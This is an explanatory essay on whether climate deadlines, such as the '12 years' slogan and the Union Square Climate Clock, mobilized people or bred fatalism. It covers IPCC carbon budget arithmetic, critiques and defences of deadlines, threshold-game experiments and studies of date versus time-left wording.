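# Did climate deadlines mobilize people or breed fatalism and distrust, and what follows for dated AI warnings?

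## What climate deadlines say and where they come from

A climate deadline is a claim that people must act on global warming by a stated date or within a stated number of years. The best-known example dates from October 2018, when newspapers reported that the world had 12 years left to limit a climate catastrophe. School strikers and politicians repeated the number, and in 2020 two artists put a countdown on a building in Manhattan. Presenting any problem with this kind of time limit is called deadline framing.

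Supporters of climate deadlines hoped that a date would make people act. Critics feared that it would persuade people they were already too late, or that scientists would lose credibility once the date passed. A similar argument has since begun over artificial intelligence, where some researchers now attach years to their warnings. Researchers have studied climate deadlines for longer.

### From a temperature limit to a date

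In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, what the lower figure would involve. The IPCC answered on 8 October 2018 with *Special Report: Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018). Governments agreed on the wording of the report's summary line by line, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*.

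Turning a 1.5°C warming limit into a deadline takes two conversions, which Asayama (2021) traces through successive IPCC reports in *Threshold, budget and deadline*.

Scientists first convert the temperature limit into a remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit for a given chance of staying under the limit. They can do this because warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that humans have ever emitted. To calculate the budget, they subtract the warming so far and the warming expected from other gases, such as methane, from the limit, then divide the remainder by the warming that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes. The budget depends on the chosen chance because scientists know the warming per tonne only within a range. Allen and colleagues put the budget from the start of 2018 at 420 billion tonnes for a 66% chance of staying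 below 1.5°C, and at 580 billion for a 50% chance.

Dividing the budget by yearly emissions, about 42 billion tonnes, then gives a length of time:

- 420 ÷ 42 = 10 years
- 580 ÷ 42 ≈ 14 years

Hausfather (2018) published the same two figures in *Why the IPCC 1.5C report expanded the carbon budget* on the day the IPCC report came out. Counted from January 2018, the smaller budget runs out at the start of 2028 and the larger one late in 2031.

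The division assumes that emissions stay constant. If they instead fall in a straight line to zero, the world emits half as much over the same period, so 420 billion tonnes would cover a decline lasting 20 years and 580 billion one lasting nearly 28. "The budget runs out in ten years" is therefore a much weaker claim than "emissions must reach zero in ten years", although the two are easy to confuse.

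The answer also looks more exact than it is. Allen and colleagues put the uncertainty from the climate's response to emissions at 400 billion tonnes in either direction, which is more than nine years of emissions. The budget also depends on which temperatures are used. The 420 billion tonne figure uses air temperature everywhere. With the usual blend of air temperature over land and water temperature at sea, the budget becomes 570 billion tonnes and the date is three and a half years later.

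Such choices had already moved the date once. Hausfather calculated that under the IPCC's previous assessment, only 120 billion tonnes would have remained at the beginning of 2018 for a 66% chance of meeting the target, or about three years of emissions. The new report raised that to ten years. The older budget came from climate models that had underestimated past emissions by about 280 billion tonnes and ran about 0.1°C too warm. That 0.1°C alone was equivalent to some 200 billion tonnes, or nearly five years of emissions. The new method started from observed temperatures and emissions instead. Scientists broadly accepted the correction, but Oliver Geden, a German climate policy researcher, told Hausfather that policymakers would take it as support for their belief that it will always be "five minutes to midnight".

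### Where "12 years" came from

Neither division gives 12. The number is simply 2030 minus 2018, and 2030 entered the story as a milestone.

Allen and colleagues compared many computer-modelled pathways for the world's emissions. In those that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot (less than 0.1°C), carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. In most of the pathways that stay below 2°C, emissions fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070. A world that missed the 45% cut could therefore still be on course for 2°C. That would be a worse outcome, and far worse for some ecosystems. The IPCC expected coral reefs to decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. But the pathways do not imply that cuts after 2030 would be pointless.

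The same year also appears in an unrelated projection in the report, that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. This is an arrival date, the forecast date of a harm or event. The 2030 date for the 45% cut is an action deadline, the date by which people must act. With the two budget calculations added, a reader of the 2018 report could find four different intervals, all starting or ending near 12 years.

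| What the date marks | Years from 2018 | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for a 66% chance of 1.5°C runs out, at constant emissions | 10 | Action deadline |
| Emissions about 45% below their 2010 level | 12 | Action deadline |
| Budget for a 50% chance of 1.5°C runs out, at constant emissions | 14 | Action deadline |
| Warming reaches 1.5°C at the current rate | 12 to 34 | Arrival date |

Journalists quickly compressed this. The headline that stuck was the *Guardian*'s *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). The article was more careful than its headline. Carbon Brief's press round-up from the same day, *Scientists urge deep rapid change to limit warming* (2018), quotes the *Guardian* as reporting a dozen years for keeping warming to 1.5°C, beyond which "even half a degree" would significantly worsen drought, floods and heat. The article described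 risks that grow with temperature, which the headline replaced with a single catastrophe. The *Washington Post* wrote that the world had "barely 10 years" to get climate change under control. The BBC called the report the "final call", though it added that the window of opportunity had not yet closed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that day that "we are running out of time", in his *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report* (2018).

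As the slogan spread, its meaning changed from speaker to speaker. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) lists the protest group Extinction Rebellion and the Swedish school striker Greta Thunberg among those who used it. It also quotes the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose words, taken literally, give an arrival date: "The world is gonna end in 12 years if we don't address climate change". Beto O'Rourke, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, gave an action deadline when he told an audience in Iowa in March 2019 that "we have no more than 12 years to take incredibly bold action". He had just called the moment "our final chance" and said that scientists were unanimous.

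Several IPCC authors objected. James Skea, a co-chair of the report, told the Associated Press that the panel "did not say we have 12 years left to save the world", and added, "The hotter it gets, the worse it gets, but there is no cliff edge," in a fact check carried by Sentinel Colorado (2019). Kristie Ebi, another author, called the 12 years "a persistent source of confusion". Media Bias/Fact Check's *FactChecking Round Two of the Democratic Debate* (2019) quotes the same objection from Kate Marvel, a NASA climate scientist, who said climate change "isn't a cliff we fall off — it's a slope we slide down."

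The fullest objection came from Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and the lead author responsible for the report's account of how close the world was to 1.5°C. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Allen (2019) rejected both readings of the slogan. If it meant that chaos would arrive after 12 years, it was wrong about both the timing and the effects. Warming had just passed 1°C and was rising by a little over 0.2°C a decade, which pointed to 1.5°C around 2040. Given the uncertainty, warming might already have been at 1.2°C and rising by 0.25°C a decade, which would bring the date forward to 2030. Even so, Allen wrote, another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike, and he asked what they would think at that point.

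Allen thought the slogan was misleading in a different way if it meant that people had 12 years in which to act. Halving emissions by 2030 requires starting at once, but a listener who hears "12 years to act" may take 2030 as the date to begin. Missing the target would not mean defeat, either. Every year without cuts leaves today's teenagers about 40 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide to remove from the air later. At £200 a tonne, Allen calculated, this adds £8 trillion a year to the bill. The bill grows both before and after 2030, with no jump at that date.

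Other scientists defended the number. Michael Mann, a climatologist then at Pennsylvania State University, told the progressive news site ThinkProgress that O'Rourke's line about 12 years was "accurate". Andrew Jones, whose think tank Climate Interactive had supplied some of the IPCC's scenarios, agreed, reasoning that cuts of 30 to 50% by 2030 would be "incredibly bold". Natalie Mahowald, a Cornell scientist who helped write the report and whom the fact-checkers had consulted, called 12 years a "robust number for trying to cut emissions" but warned against overly dire descriptions of what would follow.

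The two camps differed more in tone than in substance. Nobody disputed that a good chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C required very large emissions cuts by 2030. ThinkProgress defended the clause about bold action but passed over "our final chance", the phrase the fact-checkers had most reason to dislike. The IPCC's work solidly supports 12 years as a deadline for completing a particular cut, but it gives no support for treating that deadline as the date when disaster arrives or after which action becomes pointless.

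When an arrival date comes, people can see whether the predicted event has happened, but an action deadline can pass without any visible change because missing it means losing an option or lowering a probability. Somebody who took the 2030 milestone for an arrival date will see that the world in 2031 is roughly the same as it was in 2029 and conclude that the scientists were wrong, even though they never predicted an event for 2030.

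### The Climate Clock

Public countdowns predate the climate debate. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created the Doomsday Clock, which expresses the danger of nuclear war, and now also of climate change, as minutes to midnight. A board of experts decides each year where to set the hands. As Asayama points out, the minutes are not a literal measure of time.

Climate campaigners preferred countdowns that ran in real time. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, began a countdown of 100 months, which ended in December 2016. The Mercator Research Institute on Global Commons and Climate Change (MCC) in Berlin built a Carbon Clock that showed the remaining carbon budget shrinking second by second. In January 2017 the progressive US news site Common Dreams (2017) reported that this clock had one year left before the budget for 1.5°C ran out. The 2018 report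 then raised the estimate of the remaining budget, and MCC reset its clock to 420 billion tonnes, enough for about nine years, according to *MCC Carbon Clock updated* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which now runs the clock. The reset came less than two years after the Common Dreams report, and the world had kept emitting carbon dioxide as usual in the meantime.

The Climate Clock in New York takes its data from the Berlin one. The artists Gan Golan and Andrew Boyd made it by taking over a giant digital display above Union Square in Manhattan. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Clock in New York Counts Down the Time Remaining*, the countdown began on 17 September 2020 at seven years, 103 days and some hours. It would therefore reach zero in the last days of 2027, when ten years from the start of 2018 should end.

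That date has since moved too. In August 2021 the Berlin institute adopted a slightly larger budget from the IPCC's next assessment, as PIK's *MCC aligns Carbon Clock with new IPCC figures* (2021) explains. Climate Clock's *A GLOBAL DEADLINE* gives the inputs now in use, which are a budget of 400 billion tonnes from the beginning of 2020, for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C, and emissions of 42.2 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the budget lasts nine and a half years, until the middle of 2029. The display runs to 22 July 2029, a few weeks later, probably because emissions dipped during the pandemic. The number of whole years left drops every 22 July, and in 2022 a crowd gathered in Union Square to watch it change from seven to six, as Our Town Downtown's *The Climate Clock in Union Square Counts Down* (2022) reported. In early December 2026 the clock shows about two years and seven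 and a half months. It is still counting down, although the UN's latest Emissions Gap report finds that an overshoot of 1.5°C can no longer be avoided, according to Shah's summary, *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

The red digits show how long the carbon budget for a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C would last if emissions never changed. Few people describe them that way. Our Town Downtown called the number the time left to reach zero emissions. Smith College's *Metronome's Climate Clock* calls it the time until it is too late to reverse the effects of global warming. Weave News' *Union Square's Climate Clock* describes a group of young people under the clock in 2025. One read the number aloud, and another asked, "Until the world explodes, or what?" One group of passers-by proves little about what most people understand, but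 the joke treats a deadline for action as the date disaster arrives, much as the loosest versions of "12 years" do.

The Berlin scientists warn against that reading, though a display above a busy square has no room for their caveats. PIK's *That's how fast the Carbon Clock is ticking* explains that the Earth will not necessarily be 1.5°C warmer when the budget runs out, partly because temperature lags behind emissions, and that the clock's apparent precision hides many uncertainties.

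The countdown also doesn't slow when emissions fall, because the calculation holds yearly emissions constant. Cuts would add time only when somebody recalculated the deadline. To address this, the makers also display figures they call lifelines. By April 2021, according to Smith College, the display included the share of the world's energy that comes from renewable sources. The project's website, Climate Clock, now lists eight more lifelines, including land under Indigenous control, divestment from fossil fuels, women's share of political leadership, and money for countries that climate change has already harmed. Climate Clock's *Our Timeline* presents them as measures of progress on solutions, to be read beside the single deadline. An opinion piece written from inside the project, Common Dreams' *As Trump Denies and Delays, the World Races to Meet the Climate Clock Deadline*, insists that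 the makers meant the clock to show people how to save the world, not when it will end. The website also states that it will never be too late for meaningful action. The makers evidently saw the risk that a countdown alone would discourage people, and designed the clock to reduce it.

Other clocks for the same 1.5°C limit, also derived from serious climate science, show different dates. The Canadian musician David Usher helped to create a separate Climate Clock that allows 500 billion tonnes from 2020, according to his *ADDING THE METRIC OF TIME TO THE GLOBAL WARMING CONVERSATION*. At constant emissions, the extra 100 billion tonnes would add more than two years. A clock at MIT instead counted down to the date when warming was due to pass 1.5°C, "by or before May 2024", and expressed the remaining time in baseball and basketball games.

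### Three possible effects

Campaigners who use deadlines hope that a date will mobilize people to protest, vote differently, support stricter policies or change what they buy. Researchers can check whether it does by looking at what people did after deadlines were publicized, and by giving some people a message with a date and others a message without one.

Critics worried most about fatalism, the belief that it is too late for action to make a difference. This is narrower than fear or gloom. Allen mentions a colleague's 11-year-old daughter who came home in tears after hearing that civilisation might not survive long enough for her to have children. A frightened child may still believe that cutting emissions would help, and may become an activist because she is afraid. According to University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*,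 critics worried that the 12-year message would go beyond fear and cause hopelessness, despair and disengagement.

The concern about distrust is that it could come later than mobilization or fatalism, when a date passes, life goes on, and people stop believing climate scientists and campaigners. Future Earth describes a 2019 argument in *Scientific American* that sceptics would use the 12-year frame to challenge the science if the world got near 2030 more or less safe and sound. An experiment that questions people minutes after they read a headline can detect mobilization or fatalism, but it cannot show whether those people will still believe scientists and campaigners in 2031.

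These effects can occur together. Wilson and Orlove (2019) reviewed research on time pressure in *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?* and concluded that it probably affects people's decisions in different directions as well as to different degrees. They expected talk of a climate "crisis" to polarize people, especially without hope or self-efficacy, the belief that one can do something about the problem oneself. They based this prediction on neighbouring fields and were writing more about words such as "crisis" and "emergency" than about dates, but it fits deadlines too. The same headline could send one student out on strike, convince another that studying is pointless, and give someone who ignored it in 2018 a reason to say in 2031 that experts exaggerate, so an average across all three might show no effect.

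## Why a deadline might spur people, discourage them or cost trust

The simplest explanation for why deadlines work is that they make a distant problem feel closer. Psychologists call how remote an event feels its psychological distance. In Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory, an event can be remote in time or place, seem unlikely, or seem to concern other people. The more remote it feels, the more abstractly people think about it. Warming "by the end of the century" is remote in most of these ways. Twelve years is about as long as a child spends at school, so a threat twelve years away should feel more real and weigh more against the burden of acting today.

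The theory also implies that a close deadline raises doubts about whether the world can nearly halve its emissions in time. People mostly ask whether a distant goal is desirable, and begin to ask whether it is feasible as it gets closer. For somebody who already sees climate change as a present problem, a date of 2030 may also make it seem more distant.

Feasibility is also central to the extended parallel process model, a widely used account of how people respond to frightening messages, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People who believe both try to reduce the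 danger, while the others try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the problem or dismissing the message as manipulation.

A deadline raises the threat by making the harm sound imminent, but twelve years can sound like enough time to act or far too little. The model therefore predicts that the same date will spur people who see something useful to do and discourage those who don't. It also predicts that a date will work better alongside a specific action, which fits the Climate Clock's display of lifelines next to its countdown. As a countdown runs, the threat gets closer and the time to respond shrinks, so a clock that encouraged people at seven years could discourage them at two.

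Witte's model fits health campaigns best, because a person can often remove a health danger alone, for instance by giving up smoking. Nobody can halve the world's emissions alone, so climate messages depend more on collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed together. People can also feel fear or avoid the subject without being fatalistic.

### The case against deadlines, and a reply

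The best-known critique of climate deadlines is *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a short commentary by five social scientists, including the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme. They accept that a date conveys urgency better than degrees of warming or tonnes of carbon, and they credit the 2030 deadline with helping the youth climate movement, but their objections concern how people respond after a deadline is set.

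A government facing a tight climate deadline can cut emissions or push the deadline back. It could, for example, decide that the carbon budget runs out only when the temperature returns to 1.5°C after an overshoot, instead of when it first passes that level. Or it could turn to solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight away. That would stop the warming quickly without any cut in emissions, but the cooling would have to continue indefinitely unless somebody later removed the accumulated carbon dioxide from the air. Asayama and his co-authors compare pushing the deadline back to excessive borrowing. They cite psychological research on scarcity, which found that people short of money or time concentrate harder on the immediate problem but neglect other things and borrow too readily.

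In the months after the 2018 report, campaigners pressed parliaments, cities and universities to declare a climate emergency. According to the commentary, a declaration that does not specify what to do lets others fill the gap, perhaps with geoengineering or more authoritarian government. A single date also encourages politicians to judge a policy by whether it meets the target and to overlook whether it is fair. The message appeals mostly to people who are already worried, while others may find it alarmist and turn against climate policy.

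Asayama and colleagues consider the loss of trust more fundamental. They expect the harm from climate change to be mostly intermittent, slow and gradual, whereas a countdown suggests sudden disaster when time runs out. When the deadline passes and no disaster follows, people may conclude that climate scientists cried wolf. Individual scientists such as Myles Allen had objected to the slogan, but the IPCC itself had not, and Asayama and colleagues called on it to challenge the deadline openly.

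Two years later Asayama developed the scarcity argument on his own. He granted that the 12-year slogan may have produced what the scarcity researchers call a "focus dividend", the extra attention people give to something in short supply. But scarcity also causes "tunnelling", in which people lose sight of whatever seems less urgent. Democratic debate is slow, so people who feel they have no time may prefer to let experts manage the problem. Asayama argues that deadlines can also lead to fatalism, because people may stop imagining any future beyond the target and see passing 1.5°C as the end of the story. To counter this, he recommends writing such as Jonathan Franzen's 2019 *New Yorker* essay, which many activists read as defeatist but which asked what would still be worth doing after 2°C.

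Neither paper measures how anyone responded to a deadline, and both extend research on individuals to governments and whole societies. One of Asayama's own examples counts against his argument. He praises the Green New Deal, the American proposal to combine climate policy with healthcare, housing and guaranteed jobs, for its breadth, and says the urgency of the 12-year slogan helped produce it. If so, the deadline widened the agenda in that case.

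In *Don't kill climate deadlines*, an angry reply to the 2019 commentary, the climate blogger Sou (2019) mainly argues that a goal without a date is not fully defined, since the world would also reach net zero by burning all its fossil fuels. People who miss a deadline often still finish the job, but they may never finish if they have no deadline. Governments also need dates because they usually plan emissions cuts over five or ten years, so a 45% cut by 2030 required plans by the end of 2020. Sou adds that closer deadlines work better than distant ones, citing research by Meng Zhu and colleagues on a "mere deadline effect", in which people who have longer to do something tend to think it is harder and put it off. On trust, Sou would rather see scientists attacked because the world did not end than blamed for letting it end.

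In much of this reply, Sou defends something the critics had not attacked, which is putting dates in a plan, with milestones along the way and a new schedule if one slips. The critics object to a date after which action is supposed to be too late. Revising that kind of date, unlike revising a milestone, means admitting that the "last chance" wasn't the last. Sou's comparisons also leave out enforcement. A supervisor can hold a doctoral student to a deadline and a bank can hold a borrower to mortgage payments, but no one has that power over the world's governments.

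An earlier deadline shows the difficulty. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, beyond 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* asked "Now what?" when that deadline arrived in 2020.

### Cliffs and slopes

The answer depends on how damage rises with temperature. If damage rises like a cliff, warming might do no harm up to 1.5°C and 100 units of harm at any temperature above that. If it rises like a slope, every tenth of a degree might add 10 units. These numbers are invented to show the logic.

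| Warming | Damage with a cliff | Damage on a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4°C | 0 | 40 |
| 1.5°C | 0 | 50 |
| 1.6°C | 100 | 60 |
| 1.7°C | 100 | 70 |
| 1.8°C | 100 | 80 |

The value of an emissions cut is the damage it prevents. On the slope, a cut that lowers warming by 0.1°C prevents 10 units of damage, whether warming falls from 1.6°C to 1.5°C or from 1.8°C to 1.7°C. If the cut costs 6 units, it is worth making in both cases. With the cliff, the cut from 1.6°C to 1.5°C prevents 100 units of damage and the cut from 1.8°C to 1.7°C prevents none.

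With a cliff, a partial effort can also be worthless. If the world is on course for 1.8°C, avoiding three tenths of a degree to reach 1.5°C costs 18 units and saves 100, while avoiding two tenths costs 12 and saves nothing. Someone who believes in the cliff and expects the world to miss 1.5°C is therefore consistent in thinking that further cuts are pointless. This kind of fatalism can come from a mistaken picture of the damage, without any panic or despair. Someone who pictures a slope can be just as pessimistic about 1.5°C and still have a good reason to cut emissions.

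The real climate probably has features of both. Many harms grow gradually, but some ice sheets and ecosystems may have tipping points, beyond which they change abruptly or irreversibly. Scientists do not know exactly where these points are. If the 100-unit drop is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5°C and 2.0°C, each tenth of a degree avoided in that range lowers the chance of reaching it by 20 percentage points, which saves 20 units on average. The expected loss therefore rises gradually across the range, and there is still reason to limit warming after passing 1.5°C.

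Picturing the limit as a cliff can discourage people who expect to miss it. But until the limit is reached, the same picture gives people a strong reason to act, because one more effort may prevent the whole loss.

### Games with a threshold

Economists and biologists have studied that incentive in laboratory games in which a group must raise enough money to prevent a loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the first of these climate games in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game, describes the original rules. Six players received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

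A player who pays an equal share of the target, €20, keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Only the 90% risk gave groups a clear financial reason to cooperate, and even then only about half of them reached the target.

Those players could not communicate, but in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), players could propose a group target and make non-binding pledges before paying. The players were 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of the game. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip a student bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

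When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss did almost as badly.

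The payoffs explain the collapse. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips and costs €6. A player who expects the others to buy their share can save €6 by buying none, but then loses €15 because the group falls short, plus €0.75 from the missing chips, so even a selfish player should pay. With an uncertain threshold, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment included. The group gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer gains only €0.20, so each player is better off leaving the contributions to others, as on the slope.

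Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, added a true slope, a version with the payment for each chip but no threshold. Groups bought an average of 49 chips with the slope, 77 with the uncertain threshold and 151 with the known one. The uncertain threshold increased contributions compared with the slope, but not by enough to prevent catastrophe. As a share of what would have been best for the group, contributions were slightly higher with the slope (49 chips out of 100) than with the uncertain threshold (77 out of 200).

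When asked why they had contributed what they did, 30% of players with an uncertain threshold and 20% of those with no threshold gave resignation or distrust of the others as their main reason, compared with none of those with a known threshold. Those who gave this reason doubted one another, a failure of collective efficacy, rather than believing it was too late.

Later experiments found a smaller effect in longer games. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played ten rounds with $40 each, and players lost 90% of their remaining money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42% chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. For other groups, the researchers narrowed this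 range halfway through, which did not help when the new range was $84 to $156. A range of $108 to $132 raised contributions significantly and lifted the chance of success to 61%, although with ten groups per version the improvement in success could have been luck.

These results are an argument for precise deadlines, even where the science is imprecise. If groups cooperate when they know where a threshold lies and fail to when it is uncertain, campaigners might do more good by naming a single year than by describing the full range of uncertainty. The uncertainty in the IPCC's 2018 carbon budget was almost as big as the budget itself, whereas in the laboratory a narrower range helped only when it extended about 10% or less to either side of the middle.

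Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment by Milinski's group, in which an extra target halfway through the game modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one. This lends some support to the sort of staged plan Sou recommends.

But players in these games were uncertain about how much they had to pay, while a deadline concerns when. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) fixed the target at 120 units for each group of six and varied the end date. Some groups knew they had exactly ten rounds. Others knew only that the game would last ten rounds on average and could end as early as the eighth round (slight uncertainty) or the sixth (high uncertainty). Players who did not know the end date paid earlier. More than 65% of the groups with a fixed date succeeded, and groups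 with a slightly uncertain date did about as well. Success fell when the date was very uncertain, but only 12 to 15 groups played each version, so the size of that drop is unclear.

Earlier theoretical work also suggested that players should delay paying when they know the moment of disaster. Allen similarly worries that people who hear "12 years to act" will take 2030 as the date to start. Groups seem to coordinate better when they know the precise amount, but knowing the precise date may encourage them to wait.

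### What the games leave out

The case for precise dates depends on players believing in the threshold. In the laboratory they had good reason to, because the experimenters announced the rules, applied them and took the money. Campaigners who name one year for an uncertain danger are asking people to believe in a threshold that is less certain than it sounds, as anyone who reads the scientists' caveats can find out. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set the threshold because a political one would not be credible. They recommend creating the missing incentive through treaties, such as by restricting trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer.

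Six or ten students exchanging pledges are more like governments negotiating than people reading a newspaper headline. The students also suffered the loss themselves within the hour, while much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people who had no say in them. Players in the basic games all started with the same amount of money. Later versions gave players unequal sums, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that the poorer players contributed disproportionately.

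Most of these games also assume the cliff. The same paper justifies the design by saying that the world either limits warming to 1.5°C or fails. Under such rules, a group that raises €118 of a €120 target can lose as much as one that raises nothing, so players who give up once the target is out of reach are acting sensibly. Using a mathematical model, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) found in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* that the way risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

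But people can fall behind without giving up. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped cooperative players keep investing after the group had fallen short, but it had no effect on committed free riders.

Games of this kind cannot detect a loss of trust, because play stops at the deadline. The students never saw a deadline pass after which nothing seemed to happen, and the experimenters never returned with a new threshold and asked the students to trust them again.

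## Experiments on deadline and countdown wording

To study how newspaper readers respond to a deadline, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message, then ask them all the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference. Several teams have varied a climate date this way, and one tested the claim that the world had 12 years left.

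### The "12 years" article

Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse published that test in 2021. According to the University of Central Florida, where Kohl worked, they divided more than 1,000 members of an online survey panel into three groups. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action on climate change, another read an article that mentioned a deadline and then rejected the idea, and the control group read nothing.

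People who read the deadline article saw climate change as a more severe threat than the control group did, and more of them wanted the government to make it a priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together. Kohl and Stenhouse found no evidence of disengagement. Readers' belief in the value of action rose, when it should have fallen if the deadline had convinced many of them that it was too late.

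That rise is a little surprising, because a date alone gives people nothing to do. Perhaps 12 years sounded like enough time to act. When the study came out, 2030 was still nine years away, and people might react differently to the same article with three years left.

The results are harder to interpret because the control group read no article, and almost any competent article on climate change might have raised concern by comparison. Comparing the two articles is more informative. Both raised efficacy above the control group's level, so people did not need a deadline to feel that they could help. Kohl suggested that the article rejecting the deadline worked because it implied that any action, at any time, makes a difference. Only the deadline article raised support for political action significantly above the control group's level.

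It doesn't follow that the deadline article raised support more than the other one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rise of 4 points over the control group is the smallest that counts as significant. If the deadline article raises support by 5 points and the other by 3, only the deadline article has a significant effect, but the 2-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

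Both articles also mentioned a deadline, and no participant read an article about climate change without one. Campaigners would need that comparison to know whether adding "12 years" helps. The experiment is decent evidence that the message did not discourage people on average, but much weaker evidence that the date itself motivated them.

Other research suggests that urgency does not easily change people's views on policy. Adrian Rinscheid, of the University of St. Gallen, and colleagues thought citizens might support quick and bold climate policies if communicators stressed the problem's urgency, but stressing urgency alone was not enough, according to Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*. The two findings are compatible because a reader can agree that the government should prioritize climate change without giving anything up, whereas a bold policy may mean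 higher prices or a ban on something the reader owns.

### "By 2030" or "in seven years"

In 2018, "12 years left" (a time-left frame) and "by 2030" (a date frame) described the same interval. Tetik and Faro's *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (2025) compared the two frames in five online studies and a field test. They later expanded the work into *The Final Countdown*, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, according to King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026).

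Tetik and Faro examined 24 years of online news articles about climate change and found that 93% used date frames. One likely reason is that a time-left frame goes out of date, so a campaign that keeps repeating the same number moves its deadline back. Beto O'Rourke was still telling voters they had 12 years in March 2019, and anyone who heard the slogan in 2020 and added 12 years would have arrived at 2032.

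The experiments suggest this inconvenience may be worth accepting, because stating the time left made threats feel nearer and drew more responses. The table gives people's ratings of how long the time until the event felt, from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long).

| Threat | What Tetik and Faro measured | Date frame | Time-left frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Amazon becomes a savannah, by 2064 or in 41 years | Felt time | 2.46 | 2.17 |
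| Andean bears face extinction, by 2063 or within 40 years | Felt time | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Andean bears die out, by 2062 or the same interval as time left | Felt time | 3.25 | 2.70 |
| Same | Share choosing the bears' charity | 41% | 54% |
| Drought displaces 700 million people, by 2030 or in 7 years | Share clicking on a news notification | 1.9% | 2.5% |

These differences are all statistically significant but fairly small. The gap for the Amazon is about a fifth of a standard deviation. When 150 people saw both versions of the drought headline side by side, 53% thought the time-left version was more urgent, 24% chose the date version and the rest saw no difference.

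How soon an event feels depends far more on the event itself than on the wording. In a study of 800 people, Tetik and Faro told some participants that Andean bears faced extinction in about 40 years and others that the bears would still have a healthy population then. The wait felt 1.9 points shorter to those who heard about extinction. Giving the time left instead of the date made the wait feel half a point shorter when the bears faced extinction and made almost no difference when they did not.

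The wording can have the opposite effect with good news. Earlier researchers had found that people waiting for money feel the wait is longer when they hear an interval rather than a date. Tetik and Faro asked 201 people to imagine either receiving or paying $3,500, and to say whether "in October 2023" or "in 5 months" made the time feel shorter. The date was the choice of 58% of those who would receive the money, while 62% of those who would have to pay chose the interval.

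Faro's explanation, in London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*, is that a time-left frame makes people feel that time is counting down. This feels like a loss to people who dread an event, because they want more time before it comes, but not to people waiting for a payment, who have no such use for the extra time.

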